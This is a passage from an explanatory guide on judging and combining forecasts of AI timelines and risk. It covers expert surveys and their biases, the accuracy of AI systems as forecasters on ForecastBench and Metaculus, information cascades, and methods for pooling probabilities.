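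Whatever the cause, most respondents can't have had a settled date in mind when they opened the survey. They seem to have worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. This is easy to miss because, with thousands of answers, the statistical margin of error around 2047 is small. That margin only covers how much the result would vary if a different sample answered the same question, so surveying ten times as many people would not bring 2047 and 2116 any closer together.

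A third approach gave a result close to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered half the distance in ten years would need another ten at the same speed. The median answer implied 19 more years. This supports 2047 only indirectly, since one area could reach human-level performance long before all of them do.

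The 2023 respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI has since done both mathematical tasks, so the respondents were badly wrong about at least part of how AI would develop.

### Merging the two answers

Adamczewski thought that publishing two dates let readers pick the one they liked. Of the first 20 articles Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the earlier date, and none gave only the later one.

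Adamczewski therefore treated the questions as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. The resulting curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski advises quoting the 20% and 80% dates and leaving out the median. He also reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

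The merged curve is fairer than quoting 2047 alone, but its exact dates depend on choices that could easily have been different. Adamczewski used the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, with "very low" confidence that this was an improvement. The original analysis used the mean, and its curve for the occupations question doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents think full automation will take many centuries or never happen. Weighting the two questions equally also affects the dates, since more than twice as many people answered the question about tasks.

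Merging also can't recover a belief that respondents never had. Someone who would answer 2045 to one question and 2115 to the other doesn't necessarily believe the midpoint, 2080. Adamczewski acknowledges that one could call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", but argues that readers still need one result.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

Lifland objected that forecasting isn't these researchers' job, and they spend only about 15 minutes on the survey. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues accept that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the disagreement and framing effects are signs of inaccuracy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the survey is still worth doing because the answers disprove what had been a common assumption, that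 nobody who works in AI worries about it causing human extinction.

Another objection is that worried researchers may be more likely to respond. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

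AI Impacts has done more than most survey organisers to limit self-selection. Its invitation mentions "the future of AI progress" but not risk. It offered every respondent in the main 2023 survey $50 and sent several reminders. About 95% of the people who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. The 15% response rate is ordinary for such a large survey, and a bigger survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of only 4%.

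The most persuasive reply is that the median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% both among all respondents and among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The second group is unlikely to have taken part because of strong views on the subject.

That makes a large distortion unlikely, but a smaller one could still change the headline result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be just under half and the median would fall below 5%. Response rates can differ by that much. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations took part at only 69% of the average rate, although this made little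 difference because they were about as worried as everyone else.

The answers about extinction also depended on how the question was framed. Respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked for the chance of this happening specifically because people couldn't control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Limiting the first question to the next 100 years left the median at 5%.

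In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute found that college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower if they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good argument that respondents meant 5%, but it is less clear that they would still say 5% after seeing examples of rare events.

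In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question about extinction rose from 5% to 10%. This doubling overstates how much more worried the researchers became, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. Across all three wordings, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and Portfolio reports that 51% did in 2024, which was enough to move the median to 10%.

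### LEAP, a panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) fixes some of these problems. When the institute presented it in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, the kind of company the AI Impacts survey tends to miss. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute will send out new rounds every month through 2028. Panellists explain their answers in writing, and the institute plans to track whose forecasts turn out to be most accurate.

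In the first three waves, experts mostly expected large effects from AI, though smaller and slower ones than company leaders were predicting.

| Question | Starting level | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that involve generative AI, 2030 | 4.1% | 18% | 10% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, end of 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from drugs AI discovered, 2040 | not given | 25% | 15% |

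They expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the existing trend. Dario Amodei had warned of overall unemployment of 10 to 20% within five years.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who consults only one expert therefore sees roughly half of the uncertainty, even if that expert describes it honestly. Forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed from each other hardly more often than would be expected by chance, which counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical and company employees are enthusiastic.

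Most LEAP questions concern 2030 or 2040, so there is little to score yet. In one early result, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. It happened about a year after these forecasts. Forecasts of 60%, 81% and 30% have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49. The median's score is respectable, but an expert could give a 60% chance by 2040 and still think there was almost no chance by 2026. Similarly, only 23% of the experts expected AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, and it had nearly done so by September 2026.

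### The revision of spring 2026

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how AI will rank among historic technologies by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Because the comparison covers the same people, newcomers can't have caused the rise, whereas on Metaculus they might. The changes were modest. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more and 11% lowered it by more.

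The wave also asked about AGI, defined as AI that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered only 80% likely. The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% of 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. News reports that compare LEAP's 2050 with the Metaculus median make the two forecasts look closer than they are.

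Some of the panel's forecasts are also inconsistent with each other, despite repeated questions and written reasons. The experts forecast that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the wave opened, so their forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. But their median date for eight hours was 2030, which implies that slightly more than one further doubling would take about three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is easier to reconcile with their forecast for the end of 2026.

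### How a vote share became a probability

LEAP asked its experts what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, rather than a slow or moderate one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into weeks. The answer, 23%, became LEAP's most quoted early result, but it was quoted as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which the question did not directly ask for.

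Critics on the EA Forum found two mistakes in how the institute had reported this. It treated the closest-matching scenario as if it had come true, and it treated a predicted vote share as a probability. A commenter named titotal analysed the second mistake in detail. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that most will choose another, answers 23% while believing that rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote. Another expert might give the same answer because they think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

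The institute corrected its report and now describes the figure as an expected share of panellists. When it asked about AGI in Wave 8, it avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

Summaries of surveys can mislead even when the questions are sound. In February 2026 the institute described superforecasters as the most "bullish" group on when AI would beat human forecasters on one of its tests. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of them had expected AI to win early because of how the test works, and had written that such a win wouldn't mean much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to play down the result, but the institute's full report included these reservations.

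### Surveys of people who already agree

Forecasts differed little by profession in LEAP, but selecting people for their beliefs affects forecasts a great deal. In February 2026 the organisers of a private meeting on existential risk surveyed the people they had invited, who included many leaders in AI safety. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033, and 73% gave at least an even chance of such AI by the end of 2035.

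No answer on extinction or disempowerment was below 5%. Because specialists in AI risk are self-selected, a high median was almost guaranteed. Self-selection probably made the forecast dates earlier too, but by less. One critic who knew the group added that the organisers had invited people with similar views and asked them to read memos by influential members. The organisers replied that many of those invited had probably answered before reading the memos.

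People who attend an event can be an even more selected group than the members of a profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Small changes to the wording and two years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

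These results still show how much the group's members disagree. The safety leaders' estimates of the risk ranged from 5 to 95%, so a reader can't get a single figure by deferring to "the AI safety community".

### What the surveys are good for

Surveys are most reliable for tracking how opinion changes, because a bias that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the comparison. Answers to the two AI Impacts questions about the date of human-level AI differ by decades, but the forecast dates for both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and again in 2024. AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, which could have distorted the comparison with 2022, but respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

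The direction of those changes is a reason to adjust the latest date. As with any old forecast, a reader should ask what the same people would say today. After two more years of progress, they would probably give a date earlier than 2042.

Surveys also suit questions on which the respondents are the authority, such as what they want, because answering these takes no forecasting skill. In 2016, 49% of the researchers thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and by 2023 the share had risen to 70%.

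Readers can use the spread of answers to check their own confidence. Someone who gives full automation by 2048 a 95% chance is more confident than at least three quarters of the researchers who answered in 2023, and should be able to name what those researchers missed. That isn't hard in late 2026, because they answered before AI could win an Olympiad gold medal. Someone who gives it less than a 1% chance is in the most sceptical quarter of the same group, and should be able to explain why the evidence from the three years since then doesn't justify a higher estimate.

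## AI systems as forecasters

Lifland's 2022 list did not include AI systems. In 2024, the median forecast from members of the public was still more accurate than any language model's, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Their figures come from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters and the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters too.

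### How an AI forecaster works

A language model can answer a forecasting question directly, but the best systems use a program to direct the model's research. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two of these systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search and a tool for running calculations, then averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting start-up, built a system that breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each and passes the useful results to several models. Another model reviews their reasoning and chooses a probability. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the probability is far from the market price, a model can revise it.

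*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that a good program adds as much accuracy as about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a system from the start-up FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A system from a rival start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The two systems' agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right, because competing systems often run on the same models. When Metaculus surveyed developers after its spring 2026 contest, nine of the ten highest-placed respondents were using GPT-5.4.

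### Results against people

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are about data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise by a certain date, and half come from prediction markets and platforms. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led on 6 July 2026 with a score of 69.3. Lightning Rod's own system was fourth with 67.7. The institute's claim of parity means that it could not statistically distinguish the top few systems from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equally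 accurate, but the institute thought the results fitted parity better than a lead for AI.

Metaculus ran a more direct comparison from January to April 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters and ten bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bots for their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from them. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

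using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That means the professionals gave the actual outcomes only about 1% more probability, a lead that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4), which corresponds to about 22% more. Individual bots were further behind, and nine of the ten professionals beat every one of them. A reader who consults a single system should therefore expect less than the team result suggests.

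In the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But luck matters a lot with only about fifty questions, and the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, so the comparison with professionals is better evidence.

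AI forecasters improved faster than the people tracking them expected. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger projected parity on ForecastBench for November 2026, and in February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

### Three objections to the claim of parity

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally do better when they discuss questions and revise their answers. Today's systems also answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, replied that another single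 round would become outdated in the same way. In the Metaculus comparison, the professionals had only a small lead over the bots. That comparison largely avoids these problems, because the professionals were forecasting at the same time as the bots and could discuss the questions.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) also criticizes the questions, noting that one of ForecastBench's leaderboards covers only data series with quick results, which suit AI best. The institute also publishes a leaderboard that includes market questions, and it waits 50 days before adding a system. It announced new data questions for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of values. It already asks some long-range questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, but nobody can score those yet.

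The most serious objection is that some systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives many of them the market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The institute discovered this itself and created a separate leaderboard for models that aren't given prices. It also scores market questions relative to the market's error, so matching the latest price earns no credit.

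Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a pure copier would score. In the table below, "difference from market" is each forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions | Difference from market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 |
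| Superforecasters | 75.6 | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 |
| Someone who submits the price shown | 70.9 | +0.008 | not given |

A forecaster that copies the market price it is shown does slightly worse than the market, because that price is ten days old. Cassi's system did better than a copier, so copying alone can't explain its score. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying. Dominus also found that no entry's lead over the market, including Cassi's and the superforecasters', was statistically significant once he corrected for having tested 527 forecasters.

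An AI system that repeats a public market price is accurate but adds no information. Most people would consult one about questions that have no market, and there is less evidence of how accurate these systems are on those questions. On market questions, the institute's own models scored 68.1 when they were given the price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. Those models couldn't search for news, so a full forecasting system should do better.

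### AI forecasts of AI progress

None of these results covers AI questions alone, and the few forecasts of AI progress that people have checked are less impressive. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI published a solution to one in September, which gives a 5% forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Combining the human and AI forecasts would not have corrected the error, because both groups made it.

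Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. All six tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. For one question, the models were told that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and had to predict when AI would reach 83%. AI reached that score in May, and every model predicted a later month.

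The test's design probably exaggerates the delay. Nearly all its questions concern advances that had happened by March 2026, so it largely leaves out advances that models wrongly expected by then. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would look slow on such a list. The models were also better at dating advances in AI than in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. Wu and colleagues tested general-purpose models, several of them old, so their results are weaker evidence about specialised systems like Cassi's.

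There are still two reasons to expect AI systems to have particular trouble with this subject. The first is that a model's training data ends months before the model is used. GPT-5.4's ended in August 2025, before AI systems could do much of the mathematics they can do now. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the training data aged, and searching for news only partly made up for the drop. A search can find the latest benchmark score, but the model's estimate of how fast such scores usually rise still comes from older text. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 had the current OSWorld-Verified score and still forecast too late a date.

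The second reason is that a model learns about AI from what people have written, including their forecasts. When asked when AGI will arrive, it can draw on the researcher surveys, AI 2027 and the Metaculus question, and a web search will turn up the same pages. If it answers 2033, it may be repeating the Metaculus median from early 2026 with new reasons. Good Judgment describes a similar case, a Financial Times test of forecasts of American interest rates. The AI system did as well as the market, but its written reasons showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

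Developers can also pass human forecasting habits on to AI systems. Metaculus instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for ordinary questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved as no, but it can work badly for questions about AI progress, as superforecasters' benchmark forecasts show.

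Telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve this. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten's author that the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

### Distant and conditional questions

Good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have scored their forecasts of events several years away. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting that far ahead. Researchers could test a model on questions about past decades, but its training data usually includes the outcomes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper reviewed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, found that telling a model to ignore what it knows still leaves a 52% gap in Brier scores between it and a model that doesn't know the outcomes.

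Many questions about AI risk are also conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments sign a treaty to slow AI development. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected this skill to improve gradually as AI gets smarter. They wouldn't guess whether AI was better at it than an average smart person, but they thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

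Even an accurate answer to a conditional question, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments sign a treaty, can mislead readers who want to know what difference the treaty makes. Governments might sign only after a frightening accident, so catastrophe could be more likely in worlds with a treaty even if the treaty itself made everyone safer. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study how well AI systems handle causal questions like this. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Success in the game would be only indirect evidence that AI systems can answer causal questions about treaties.

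### Where they belong and how to use one

Where an AI forecaster belongs in the ranking depends on the question. By Lifland's criteria it looks like an excellent source, because it has good scores, can read hundreds of pages about a question, and was trained on far more AI research than most superforecasters have read. However, these strengths didn't prevent the Millennium Prize error.

For events that resolve within a few months and leave plenty of public evidence, such as elections, court rulings and company filings, the best AI systems deserve about as much weight as teams of superforecasters. They are also much cheaper, since a human superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take about a week, according to Hindustan Times. On AI benchmarks and revenue, specialists with good forecasting scores should get more weight than AI systems until those systems build up a record on such questions.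 On the date of AGI or the chance of catastrophe, an AI system's forecast deserves very little weight as a separate opinion.

An AI system can still help a reader check someone else's forecast. Suppose a specialist expects AI to automate AI research in 2028 because METR's time horizon has been doubling every four months. A reader could ask an AI system for the latest measurements and for the chance that METR reports another doubling within four months. If the system gives 20%, it may have found a slowdown that the specialist missed or be working from old data, and the reader should be able to tell which by checking its sources.

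It is better to get the AI system's forecast before showing it the specialist's, because it may otherwise move towards that number. It also helps to ask twice, once with other people's forecasts off limits, and use the difference between the answers as a rough estimate of how much the system borrowed. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good model for the comparison. It sets forecasts from experts, Metaculus and AI systems side by side and includes the AI systems' reasons, so readers can see where they disagree.

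The reasons behind an AI system's forecast matter most when the forecast is unwelcome. Astral Codex Ten's author, who supports a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, got forecasts of the chance of one from two systems, which gave 1% and 2.2%. He set the numbers aside because he thought the question was too unlike the ones these systems are good at, though he admitted that this looked bad. His argument would be stronger for a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because questions about what governments will agree to are more familiar in forecasting. It would be better to check what each system had assumed about AI progress. If it assumed slow progress, it may have underestimated how much pressure governments will face to agree. If it assumed fast progress and still gave 1%, the treaty's supporters should take that number more seriously.

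## Combining the forecasts into one

A reader who consults several sources gets several probabilities but needs a single one to act on. Merging them takes little arithmetic, and most of the work is making sure beforehand that the forecasts answer the same question and that no opinion is counted twice.

### Matching the questions

It helps to write down one question, with an event, a deadline and any conditions, before looking at anyone's forecast. Suppose the question is whether AI will kill at least 95% of people by 2100. Samotsvety's 25% is for a different event, an AI takeover, and is conditional on no other catastrophe happening before advanced AI arrives.

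Multiplying the 25% by the chance that no such catastrophe comes first removes the condition. If that chance is 95%, the 25% becomes about 24%. Some takeovers would leave most people alive, and if half of all takeovers would, the figure falls to about 12%. The Metaculus forecast of 2 to 2.5% already concerned deaths, so the gap shrinks from about elevenfold to about fivefold. The 95% and the 50% are guesses, and the 12% figure leaves out deaths that AI could cause without taking over. But averaging 25% with 2.25% directly also relies on guesses, because it assumes both factors are 100%.

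Only two of the team's five published answers assume that no catastrophe happens first. The other three, given to questions from the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, do not. This may explain why Samotsvety gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 but AGI only 73%, even though the foundation's definition of AGI was about as demanding as the definition of transformative AI. If the forecasters put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at 10%, the 81% would fall to 73%.

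The team's 38% chance of existential catastrophe is instead conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. A reader who thinks that is 60% likely would multiply the two to get 23%, then add the risk from AGI that arrives later.

Deadlines need the same care, because "by 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. In the Metaculus forecast of February 2026, the probability rose from 25% in 2029 to 50% in 2033, so a one-year difference in the deadline changes the forecast by about six percentage points.

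Some forecasts can't be converted but still set an upper or lower limit. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.4% chance must give existential catastrophe by then at least 0.4%. Legg gives minimal AGI before 2028 a 65% chance, so he must give anything harder by the same date at most 65%. The combined forecast should leave out any forecast that sets no useful limit and has no plausible conversion, as well as any year given without a probability.

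### Tracing the opinions back

Clarke suspected that most AI timelines trace back to about ten people, and thought this could make forecasters overconfident because they would believe they had more evidence than they did. It could also produce small groups that talk mostly to each other and settle on similar dates for no good reason.

Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter on Clarke's post, said that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later, and Hassabis deserves credit for that, but the people Gaensbauer heard from in 2018 had given him roughly one forecast between them.

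Clarke later surveyed forum users about whom they deferred to and grouped the answers by shared assumptions and arguments. Cotra, her biological anchors report, Karnofsky and Christiano formed an Open Philanthropy cluster. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, formed another, and Kokotajlo was alone in a third. Clarke suspected that some of the others named also deferred to people in these clusters, so there were probably fewer separate opinions than appeared in the chart.

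A simple way to use such clusters is to pool the forecasts within each one, then treat each pooled forecast as a single source. The membership of a cluster can change over time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt now influence each other's dates so openly that they belong in the same cluster.

Copying can be sensible for each person and still mislead everyone else. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) describes an experiment in which people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each person saw one private draw, heard all the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess.

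Suppose one urn has two red balls for every black one, and another has the reverse. People take turns drawing a ball privately from one of the urns and guessing aloud which urn it is. The first two draw red and guess the red urn. The third draws black, but two reds against one black still favour the red urn by 2 to 1, so the third person sensibly guesses red too, and so does everyone afterwards, whatever they draw. Economists call this an information cascade. After ten guesses of red, someone who took them for ten independent draws would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1. Only the first two guesses reflected what people drew, so the real odds are 4 to 1, and such a run is wrong one time in five.

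Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses allowed them, but they may not last long. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran much longer sequences in *Self-correcting information cascades* and found that cascades soon broke down, usually in favour of the correct urn. AI forecasters also get new evidence all the time, unlike the people in the experiments. However, a cascade breaks only if somebody acts on their own draw, which for forecasters means publishing their independent impressions.

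### How many opinions a group is worth

Partial overlap is more common than outright copying. Let n forecasters each have errors with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For k forecasters with unrelated errors the variance would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

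k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent ones. As more sources are added, their worth approaches one divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such sources are worth less than 1.7 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) developed this analysis in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

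The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It is for estimates of a quantity, such as a date, and applies only loosely to probabilities. It also doesn't account for a bias that everyone shares, such as the one that made nearly all the XPT's participants underestimate language models.

Nobody has measured r for forecasts of AGI, because there are no outcomes yet. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects figures from other fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five facts, had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were equally correlated, the thirteen would be worth 1.6 independent forecasters. Correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between people's forecasts,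 though, and the correlation between their errors may be lower, because two forecasters can agree when both are right.

In Broomell and Budescu's model, people agree mainly because the facts they use are correlated, so two forecasters can look at different evidence and still make similar errors. For AI, one forecaster might rely on benchmark scores and another on METR's time horizons, but both measures rise when companies release better models.

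Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few sources. If the correlation between sources' errors (r) is 0.6, averaging two sources cuts the error variance by 20% compared with using one, five sources cut it by 32%, and no number of sources can cut it by more than 40%. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds this pattern of sharply diminishing gains when averaging larger and larger groups of professional economic forecasters from a long-running survey.

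A less accurate source can therefore be worth consulting if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a reader already relies on one specialist. Adding a second, equally accurate specialist whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's gives the reader the equivalent of 1.1 independent specialists. Adding an outsider with twice the error variance but unrelated errors gives the equivalent of 1.5, if the reader gives the outsider a third of the weight. Someone who follows Kokotajlo closely may therefore learn more from an economist on the LEAP panel than from Lifland.

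### Two ways to average

The weighted average of probabilities is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to one. The main alternative is the weighted geometric mean of odds. Convert each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), raise each to the power of its weight and multiply:

O = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × … × (pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^wₙ, and then P = O/(1 + O).

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this second method as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds.

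The two methods give similar answers for moderate probabilities and very different ones near zero. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. Averaging gives about 25%, and the geometric method gives about 3%. If both experts are well calibrated, 3% is more sensible, because the first must have strong evidence to be so confident, while the second may know nothing.

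The geometric method can go badly wrong, however, if the extreme number is careless. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this objection with the example of a source that gives 0.0000000001%. A simple average of that number and a forecast of 10% is about 5%, while the geometric method gives about one in three million. Readers who want to use the geometric method on forecasts of extinction should first check that the very low numbers come from people who meant them. Samotsvety's practice of dropping the highest and lowest answers gives some protection.

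Averaging probabilities can instead make the combined forecast underconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that this can happen even when each forecast is well calibrated, because disagreement between the forecasters spreads out the average. The extra spread is useful when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey were overconfident about revenue, which is an argument for averaging probabilities on similar questions.

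The geometric method can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Pooling each outcome separately gives it about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others. For AI dates, an easy way to avoid this is to pool the probabilities of arrival by 2030, by 2040 and so on, using the same weights each time, and then subtract to get the chance of arrival between two dates.

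A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same evidence as it builds up but stop at different times. The experts who had seen more tended to give more extreme forecasts, and the geometric method beat the plain average over a wide range of settings. Forecasters of AI progress are in much the same position, because they follow the same news and some are further behind. The commenter added that results on Metaculus questions also favour the geometric method. The geometric method is a reasonable default when each forecaster has considered all the evidence they know of.

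Epoch AI pooled five models of AI timelines by averaging their probabilities, because each model started from different assumptions and the weights could represent the chance that those assumptions were right. Using the models' rounded figures for 2050, averaging gives 29% and the geometric method gives 24%. Epoch AI warned that its combined timelines were even more sensitive to the pooling method than to the weights, though this was less true of the forecasts based on judgment.

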